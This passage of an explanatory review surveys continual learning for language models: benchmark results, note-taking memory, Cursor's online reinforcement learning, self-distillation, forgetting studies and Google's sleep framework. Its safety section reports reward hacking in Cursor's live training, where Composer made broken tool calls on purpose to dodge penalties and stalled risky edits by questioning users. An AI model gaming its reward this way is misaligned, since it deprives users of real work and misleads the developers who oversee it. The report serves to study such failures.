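| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 | Which traits matter across five differing studies | Estimates close to the true rates |
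| Answering questions from a database | 40 | What the obscure table and column names mean | Correct answers after few queries |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates for products and cities | Small errors |

Conditions also change partway through. After question 20, for example, the database gets a new column of electronics prices but keeps the outdated one, so a query that worked before still runs and returns the wrong answer.

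To measure learning gain, the researchers run each system twice, once with everything it has carried forward and once from a fresh start on every task. For task $t$,

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{fresh start}}.$$

Suppose three radio transmitters occupy 18, 22 and 20 MHz of the spectrum, and the last is silent during a scan. A system with no memory of earlier scans reports only the 40 MHz it can detect. The score is the overlap between the reported and true frequencies divided by their combined range, so this system scores 40/60, or 0.67. A system that remembers the silent transmitter reports all 60 MHz and scores 1, a gain of 0.33.

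To combine jobs with different units, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{average with experience} - \text{average from fresh starts}}{\text{maximum} - \text{average from fresh starts}}.$$

Over the 90 scans, GPT-5.4 with its full history scored 46.2 points out of 90, compared with 19.8 from fresh starts. Its normalised gain was therefore $26.4/70.2$, or 38%.

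Nobody could reach 100% on this scale. The radio score counts 13 channels from the first scan onwards, but some of them don't transmit until the last third of the test. A perfect score on the database would mean answering all 40 questions without any exploratory queries. The percentages therefore understate how much of the learnable material a system has learned. They also can't be used to compare models with people, because the benchmark has no human scores yet. Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, says it is working on human baselines for some of the jobs.

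### Full history against managed memory

The researchers compared four kinds of managed memory with the simplest system, which kept the entire history in the context as long as it fit. With Notepad, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each task. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, compact the conversation when it grows long.

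On 25 November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 combinations as the paper, but with somewhat different scores. In the reward column, 0% represents the reward GPT-5.4 achieves from fresh starts.

| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
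| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 15.5% | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 8.1% | $13 |
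| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6% | 3.6% | $15 |

The paper concludes that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The reward results support this for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Pro got more reward with Notepad. The conclusion is weaker for gain, where Claude Code matches the full history when both use the same model, and Mem0 exceeds the full history with GPT-5.4. Mem0 has a higher gain but a lower reward because it scored lower from fresh starts.

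Those fresh-start scores are also uncertain. The researchers ran most systems five times with experience but measured each fresh-start baseline only once, so the published error margins leave out chance variation in the baseline. On the survival estimates, subtracting the published gains from the rewards gives five different baselines for GPT-5.4, ranging from 0.38 to 1.38 out of a maximum of about 3.2, depending on the software around it. Either the software greatly affects the score even when it has nothing to remember, or one run isn't enough to measure the baseline. Differences of a few percentage points in gain therefore mean little.

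The results also vary from job to job. Notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the best sales forecasts, scoring 10.1 out of 12 compared with 4.3 from fresh starts. At poker, the same combination won 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting), compared with 317 from fresh starts and 340 when the model had the full history instead of notes. This may be because the growth rates in the sales data never change, whereas the poker opponents do, so notes on one opponent mislead the model against the next.

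The jobs were also fairly short. Asawa says they may not have pushed full context far enough to expose its limits, and doesn't expect full context to be the eventual solution. Systems that change their weights haven't yet been tested on the benchmark, and the models that have been tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer models have since begun to benefit from their notes in Epoch AI's board game, so they might do better on this benchmark too.

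### Experience that misleads

After scoring 0.945 in one sales run, the model concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and lowered its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. The next score was 0.936, so the model concluded that it had predicted too few and raised its forecast to 321 in the first year, growing to 580 by the fifth. A sensible forecaster would have tried something between the two estimates, but the model responded only to the latest score. The feedback was also poor, because a single score for 75 forecasts doesn't show which ones were wrong or in which direction.

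In a survival run, the model had notes on three earlier studies when it reached the fifteenth task. The new data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The earlier studies had covered some of these groups, but the model wrongly decided that the groups belonged to a different kind of study and didn't use the information. It gave all 28 the same estimates and earned almost no reward.

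Continual Learning Bench also separately measures performance on the first task after each change in conditions, when a system has only older experience to use. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on these tasks, whether it used its full history or ACE. Nearly all its improvement came from repeated tasks under the same conditions. Notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried over the most from earlier conditions, though it adapted less well to new information.

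### Other tests of notes and skills

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, also found that saved experience can make an agent worse. They built sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which the solution to an early task was designed to help with a later one, and compared them with ordinary sequences. The designed sequences showed the difference between good and bad memory designs more clearly than the ordinary ones, which hardly showed it. This supports Asawa's argument that a test needs something worth learning. However, a high score on such a test may overstate how much memory would help in a job where consecutive tasks have little in common.

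*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) suggests one reason for the harm. In its code repair tests, a lesson from one family of bugs could hurt the agent's work on others. Across 27 sequences, an agent that sorted its lessons by family scored 0.055 higher than one that saved no lessons and 0.063 higher than one that used every lesson on every family, so using unsorted lessons was slightly worse than having none.

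Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, tested the quality of the notes models write. A model saw one example of a task and wrote a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for tasks of that kind. SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* page reports that accuracy on the 20 tasks was 10% without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. Skills written by models raised accuracy only to between 27% and 31% on average, depending on the method. The models had similar trouble in Epoch AI's board game, where they could follow a detailed guide but didn't work one out for themselves.

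The written skills worked about as well on new cases as on the original example, so they weren't too closely tied to it, but they left out steps that every case required. A stronger model didn't necessarily write better skills. When models wrote a skill in a single attempt, accuracy was 38.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28.2% with the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

Hints from a teacher helped four of the six models more than reviewing their own work did, but two Gemini models did so much worse with the hints that the average fell to 27.5%, below the 31.1% for self-review. The page still presents hints as more useful. Unlike Continual Learning Bench, this test gives the model only one example of each task to learn from, so it measures how well a model can write instructions and not whether it keeps improving.

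Some benchmarks use longer sequences of office work, but their scores don't always isolate learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and the later levels build on the earlier ones. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the levels. Giving agents feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but this gain doesn't show how much experience on earlier tasks helped.

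### Weeks, months and years

Very little evidence covers real weeks or months. *SCLATE* (2026) comes closer than most, with ten models working through 346 rounds spread over simulated days. In some of its tests, the software stops the agent after each session, so anything it needs later must come from saved memory. Every form of memory worked better than none. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, mostly with an agent called Hermes, whose own notes were already good.

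The simulated days pass only as dates in the text the agent reads. That matters less than it would for a person, because a saved note doesn't fade, though the software may delete it, as Codex does after 90 days. The risk comes from what happens in the meantime. If the company changes its lease rule and hundreds of new notes pile up, a search may return the old rule. A realistic test would need months' worth of work and changes, even if a computer ran through it in a day. None of these benchmarks includes anything comparable to Bahrick's study of people who had learned Spanish up to fifty years earlier.

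A model's weights retain none of this experience by themselves. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, which they divide into ten equally weighted areas. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists zeros for all three parts of that area, which cover memory for associations, meaning and exact wording. The website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only these two models in August 2026. A current assistant that can save notes would probably pass some of these tests, so its score would depend on whether the testers counted its files as part of its memory.

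## Training a model on its own use, from Cursor to self-distillation

After releasing a model, a developer can keep training its weights on users' reactions to its output, instead of relying on notes and long contexts. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this several times a day.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

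### Learning from the Tab key

Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose Cursor wants it to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

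which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The reward Cursor really uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

The training is on-policy, meaning it needs users' reactions to suggestions from the current version of the model. So after every update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions to it. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, while most developers released a new model only every few months.

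The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79. The model had mainly learned to leave out suggestions that people didn't want.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round uses billions of tokens from real use and takes about five hours. They see an advantage over practice in simulated projects, because the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users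 sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small, but further rounds can add to them several times a day.

### One lesson for everyone or a different one for each user

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that Tab learns the same thing from all its users, namely which edits people accept. He had not seen a released model update its weights to learn different things for different users. One person's sessions would be enough to teach another person, but they contain too little data for current training methods.

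Pooling data from many users lets Cursor detect small improvements much sooner. Suppose an update raises the acceptance rate from 25% to 26%. By a rough calculation, Cursor would need about 15,000 suggestions from each version to distinguish that change from chance. Tab receives about 4,600 requests a second, so Cursor could collect the data within minutes even if Tab answered only a fraction of them with a suggestion. A single programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would need 150 days to provide the same amount of data.

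The accounts department can't pool its data in this way. It may have to decide ten times a month whether a repair counts as an investment, and another company may decide differently. A model trained on both companies' bookings would learn a mixture of two rules.

Separate weights for each company would keep the rules apart but cost more to run, because a provider saves computing by processing many customers' requests together, and requests processed together must use the same weights. For this reason, the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the first updates after release will be shared across customers, and that large companies may later pay for their own versions. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

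### Why a transcript is a poor target

The simplest way to put a session into the weights would be to train the model to predict the session's text. Patel objects that people get better at a job by keeping a few lessons from each day and forgetting the rest, not by memorising a transcript.

A transcript of a morning in the accounts department might contain forty invoices, two wrong bookings, the manager's corrections and a discussion about lunch. Ordinary training weights every token equally, so it would teach the model to reproduce the wrong bookings along with the corrections. The useful lesson might be a single sentence about how to book repairs, and the model would need to apply it to invoices that look different.

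Reinforcement learning avoids copying the transcript, but it needs a reward and many attempts. The morning happened only once, and perhaps nobody scored it.

### The model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation uses a model's ability to learn from its context to produce a training signal for its weights. The same model plays two parts. The student sees only a task, while the teacher also sees helpful material, such as notes from the session or a worked example. Training then goes as follows:

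1. The student attempts the task without the extra material.
2. The teacher reads the student's attempt and, at every position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student makes a new attempt with its updated weights. In some versions the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and in others they stay fixed.

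The distance between two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, is their Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two sets agree. If $x$ is the task, $c$ the extra material and $y$ the student's attempt, the method minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

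Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the attempt before position $t$. The average is over the student's own attempts, which makes the method on-policy. Some researchers swap the two distributions in the divergence.

Suppose the invoice is for a new engine in an old delivery van, and the manager has explained that parts which extend a vehicle's life count as investments. The student writes "Book this as", and up to that point the teacher largely agrees with it. For the next word, the student gives "repairs" 70% and "investment" 30%, while the teacher, which has the manager's explanation in its context, gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence at this position is

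$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 1.03.$$

If training moves the student to 40% and 60%, the divergence falls to 0.31, and it reaches zero at 10% and 90%. Nearly all of the change is to the one word that matters. A pass-or-fail reward for the month's accounts would have applied equally to every word of every entry.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using this method to train a large commercial model. In one example, the agent makes hundreds of valid tool calls and one call to a tool that doesn't exist. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder that lists the available tools just before the mistake, and uses the model with the reminder as the teacher for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole attempt.

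The extra material can also come from users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's reply to a model's answer. For example, if the user replies that the engine is an investment, the model with that reply in its context acts as the teacher for its own earlier answer.

### New skills with less forgetting

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that self-distillation limits forgetting. The researchers taught a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to answer chemistry questions, choose the right software tool for a request, or answer medical questions. For each training question, the teacher had an expert's response in its context. They compared self-distillation with supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, and with fine-tuning followed by a repair stage that trains the model back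 towards its original behaviour on general prompts.

In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy on the new skill and the second is the average score on six older tests, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
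| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation did better than supervised fine-tuning on every new skill and lost at most one point on average from the old ones. The score for following instructions fell further after the chemistry training, from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while fine-tuning lost much of each skill once training moved on to the next.

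They also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. Training on the plain text of the articles, much like training on a transcript, produced fully correct answers to only 9% of questions. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raised this to 80%, and self-distillation to 89%. A model that had the right article in its context reached 91%. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, self-distillation got 98% correct and fine-tuning got 80%.

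But GPT-5 had written questions and answers about the articles, and the teacher saw the right answer as well as the article. When the teacher saw only the article, the result was 75%. A week of office work doesn't come with questions and correct answers, so a person or another model would have to write them.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The idea of training on the student's own attempts came partly from an earlier finding about reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at the same level of new skill. With reinforcement learning, scores on older tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning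 reached similar skill only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, they used a small network trained to classify pictures of clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. If the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives a probability of 50% to "4", 30% to "2" and 20% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can make it always right by removing the odd answers and scaling up the others, to 62.5% and 37.5%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. Fine-tuning on data that label every even digit "2" also makes the network always right, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$, more than five times as large.

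Across hundreds of training runs, the network's loss of skill with clothes closely followed this kind of divergence, although the researchers measured it only on the digits. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. (They measured from the old probabilities to the new. The direction in the example explained 93% in the small network.)

When the researchers fine-tuned the small network on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its existing answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces forgetting because its solutions stay close to the model's existing answers. It tends to find such solutions because it can reward only answers that the model already gives. The model did not need to learn from wrong answers, since a version trained only on its own correct answers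 worked about as well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the earlier finding that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. In their experiments, the weights appeared unchanged because of rounding. When they stored the weights in a more precise number format, reinforcement learning changed weights throughout the network, and performance was identical. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than the divergence did.

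### Tests that gave other results

Later experiments show that neither on-policy training nor a small divergence guarantees retention. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused clear forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found less forgetting partly because they used tasks old enough to have appeared in pretraining. They also argue that a model's answers can stay stable on a new task while shifting on an unrelated old one, so divergence on the new task is a reliable sign of forgetting only when the two tasks are similar.

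*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) also found a weak link between drift and forgetting, after training 27 versions of a 7-billion-weight model. The correlation between divergence and change in old skills was −0.19 for divergence per token and −0.48 for divergence over whole answers, where −1 would mean that more drift always came with more forgetting. Average scores on old tests changed by at most 3 points, so there was little forgetting to predict. Drift depended more on the kind of text the teacher saw than on who had written it. Switching between a worked solution, feedback and a rephrased question typically changed the divergence per token about sevenfold, while switching the author changed it by a factor of only 1.4.

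A longer sequence of training produced much worse results. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a form of self-distillation to teach a model mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, then fell to 34.4% by the end. Tool use finished at 9.9%, down from 48.9% in the original model. A model trained with reinforcement learning instead reached only 44.7% in mathematics at first, but it finished above its starting level in every category.

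These results conflict with the three-skill experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. Wang and colleagues attribute their results to the teacher, which passes on its own errors and habits of style as it corrects each token. If the teacher's weights follow the student's too quickly, it picks those faults back up from the student and reinforces them. In one such version, scores fell to nearly zero after the third stage. Holding the teacher fixed for ten steps at a time largely repaired the damage in mathematics, where the average over five tests rose from 65.3% to 71.8%.

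### Mistakes, wrong lessons and private data

Patel says an error early in an attempt can leave the teacher's later corrections of little use. Once the student has booked the van engine as a repair, the rest of its answer may calculate the tax on a repair, and the teacher has to score words it would never have written. One proposed remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the first error onwards.

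Learning from a teacher that already has the answer can also make a model less likely to reconsider its reasoning when it should. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied models that reason at length before they answer. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" often mark where such a model reconsiders. The teacher had the full solution and no need to reconsider, so training made these words less likely. All five models got worse at competition mathematics, and the smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

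The loss appeared when the models were allowed tens of thousands of tokens. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. That may help explain why self-distillation raised a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7% in Shenfeld and colleagues' work. Booking an invoice is probably more like answering those medical questions than solving competition mathematics problems.

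The method also depends on the model drawing the right lesson from its context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when its context included an expert's response to the same problem. Real sessions seldom contain such clear guidance. In Continual Learning Bench, one model cut its forecast for a bed frame far too sharply after a single sales score. Self-distillation would train that mistake into the weights, where it would be harder to find and delete than in a file of notes. Patel imagines users giving a thumbs up at the end of a week before the model learns from it, but one thumbs up could approve a good week that included a bad lesson.

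Small models make poor teachers because they learn less from context. In chemistry, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. This trend suggests that larger models would gain more, but 14 billion weights is still small. Cursor has used the method on a much larger model but hasn't published its separate effect on old skills. Self-distillation also takes about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning, and students sometimes learn to use phrases like "Based on the text" even when they are given no text.

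Patel expects future models to improve from everyone's sessions, which would bring back the risk of leaking one company's information to another. Privacy can also make forgetting harder to prevent, because a developer may not be allowed to keep old users' data for replay, as Luo and colleagues note.

### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Some evidence supports Yejin Choi's warning that the results of safety tests done before release may not hold once a model has changed. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, in which training on a series of new tasks weakened models' general abilities, their safety training and their ability to follow instructions. This can happen even when the new tasks are harmless. Instruction following was also the old skill that declined most in the chemistry experiment, although the test of it checks things like the format or length of an answer,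 not whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Cursor runs automatic tests on each new version of Composer and releases it only if they show no significant decline. These tests can catch a lost skill but are less suited to catching a new bad habit that arises from the reward itself. Cursor has found two such habits in live training. At first, it threw away examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

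Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to hide than a simulation does, because people who want working code notice when they don't get it. But this protects only against faults that users can see. An accountant may not notice a plausible but wrong booking until the audit, and by then the model could have learned from hundreds of approvals.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that updating weights after release would have serious implications for AI safety research that assumes frozen weights. The amount of testing needed would depend heavily on whether customers share a model. A single shared model updated every five hours would go through about 1,750 versions a year. A provider that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 companies every week would have 52,000 versions a year to test, each trained on data that its testers might not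 be allowed to see.

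## Fast and slow memory in Google's sleep framework

Self-distillation moves a lesson from a model's context into its weights, where it shares space with everything else the model has learned. People seem to have two memory stores that learn at different speeds. Much of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient who had lost large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and the tissue around it in an operation. HM could remember almost nothing that had happened since the operation or in the weeks and months before it, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact.

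The theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, explains this pattern. The hippocampus records an episode quickly. It later reinstates the same activity in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each time the connections there change a little. An old memory consists of these accumulated changes, so hippocampal damage destroys only what the cortex hasn't yet absorbed. Suppose each reinstatement gives the cortex 1% of what it still lacks of the memory. After $n$ reinstatements, the cortex holds $1 - 0.99^n$ of the memory, which is 18% after 20 and 90% after 230. In people the process can take 15 years or more. McClelland and colleagues think the slowness is useful because it lets the cortex mix new experiences with old ones, as replay does in artificial networks.

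Much of this replay happens during sleep. In a 2026 study of mice described by Neuroscience News, cells in the hippocampus repeated their waking patterns at night, in bursts called sharp-wave ripples, and kept the route to the cortex open. György Buzsáki, a senior researcher on the study, warned in Technology Networks that work on mice in a controlled setting doesn't support firm conclusions about the human brain.

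### Protecting memories branch by branch

Brains may also protect old memories by controlling where learning happens. A neuron receives its inputs on branches called dendrites. In *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (2026), Onasch, Miehl and colleagues simulated neurons with several dendrites. Context-dependent inhibitory signals allowed learning on some dendrites and blocked it on the rest.

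Both facts in the two-weight network relied on the same weight. In the simulation, one neuron can take part in memory A through one branch and in memory B through another, so the memories share neurons but not connections. *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the research group's Munich network, reports that the model could recall a memory from part of the original input and use sounds to tell apart ambiguous images. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* (Wilmes and Clopath, 2023) had already proposed that this kind of control allows large changes without making a network unstable.

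The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that the new mechanism still needs experimental confirmation. The mechanism also depends on a signal that identifies the context, and everyday situations are seldom labeled. The two theories are compatible, since a brain could both replay its memories and restrict which branches change.

### From Titans to Hope

Google researchers have tried to give language models something between a context that vanishes and weights that never change. *Titans*, a 2024 design by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, adds a small memory network whose weights $M$ change while the model reads. For each new token $x_t$, the update is

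$$S_t = \beta S_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha)M_{t-1} + S_t.$$

$\ell$ is the memory's error in recalling the information that goes with the token. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is large when the input is surprising. The term $\beta S_{t-1}$ carries over some of the surprise from earlier tokens, and $\alpha$ makes old content fade. After forty invoices with the same payment terms, another with those terms hardly changes the memory, but one with unusual terms changes it a lot.

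Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare today's language models with patients like HM, who keep their distant past and the immediate present but form no lasting memories in between. In their terms, a transformer has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, and the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, stop changing after training. Their model Hope combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. Block $k$ collects its corrections over $C_k$ steps and then applies them together:

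$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_k \text{ steps}} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_k; x_t).$$

When the blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps, the fastest block updates ten times for every update to the slowest. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned. Slower blocks keep it longer, so the model can recover part of what a fast block has lost.

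*Nested Learning* also likens the different rates to brain waves, from gamma waves at 30–150 cycles a second to slow waves below 8. The comparison is loose, because even a slow wave lasts only a second or two, while the cortex may take years to absorb a memory.

### What happens during sleep

Hope delays forgetting, but new knowledge still competes with old for a fixed number of weights. On 27 October 2026, Behrouz and Mirrokni announced a remedy in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. While the model is awake, its fast blocks learn from new data. It sleeps whenever a fast block is about to update and could lose what it has stored. During sleep it receives little or no outside data and works mostly with text it generates itself.

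Sleep begins with consolidation, which moves knowledge from a fast block to the next slower one:

1. The algorithm calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It keeps the model as it stands as the teacher. The student is a copy with the new weights in the fast block and a small extra set of weights, called an expert, in the slower block.
3. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher. All the student's other weights stay frozen.
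4. It applies the fast block's update, adds the expert to the slower block, and clears any experts that the fast block had gained in earlier sleeps, which frees their space.

The slower block therefore receives a correction, not a transcript or a copy of the fast block's weights. This correction lets the model keep behaving as it did before the update.

The training signal in step 3 combines self-distillation with a reward for imitation. The teacher writes a text, and the student sees the beginning and continues it. A separate frozen model gives 1 point if the student's continuation means the same as the teacher's and 0 if it doesn't. A further score measures how closely the tokens match:

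$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one text into the other}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

or zero if the texts need too many edits. If two tokens out of ten differ, this score is 0.8. Behrouz and colleagues added the imitation reward because the student had stored the teacher's knowledge but didn't make good use of it.

The second phase is "dreaming", which extends an earlier method called SEAL. The model reads material such as a passage of text and writes several training texts about it. At each layer of experts, it also switches on one expert at random to bring in unrelated knowledge. The algorithm keeps the most promising texts and a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy improves on the task, its text gets a reward of 1, and the model learns to write more texts like it. The paper says dreaming needs no human supervision, but the reward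 requires a way to measure improvement, such as questions with known answers.

### What the sleep experiments measured

In some of the tests, models learned material in sequence. On three collections of short texts, models with 3 and 8 billion weights had to learn new categories as they arrived, such as types of request from bank customers. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than Hope alone, elastic weight consolidation, or learning from context. In another test, the model learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu, one after the other, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its gains, while Hope with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Updating the slowest block more often worsened results on long documents, which fits the theory of fast and slow memory.

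To test dreaming, the researchers trained models on passages from Wikipedia and then asked questions about them without showing the text again.

| Method | Correct after 1 passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |

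Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, and SEAL alone achieves most of that gain. This part of the experiment also trained the model on all 200 passages in a single run, so it doesn't show whether the model would forget the first passage while learning the last.

On a selection of ARC puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights scored 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts each, so these scores represent 32 and 29 correct attempts out of 40. The researchers had left out puzzles that standard methods couldn't solve.

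On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights scored 79.2% after consolidation, 76.6% after ordinary self-distillation and 73.8% before any extra training. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain over self-distillation is less than one problem. Without the added experts, which are meant to provide room for new knowledge, the model still scored 78.2%. These scores measure reasoning skill and give little evidence about retention.

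### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, protected old knowledge without a sleep phase. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one feedforward layer with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up the few slots that match best and mixes their contents.

Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also serve grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot $i$ by how specific it is to the new data:

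$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1},$$

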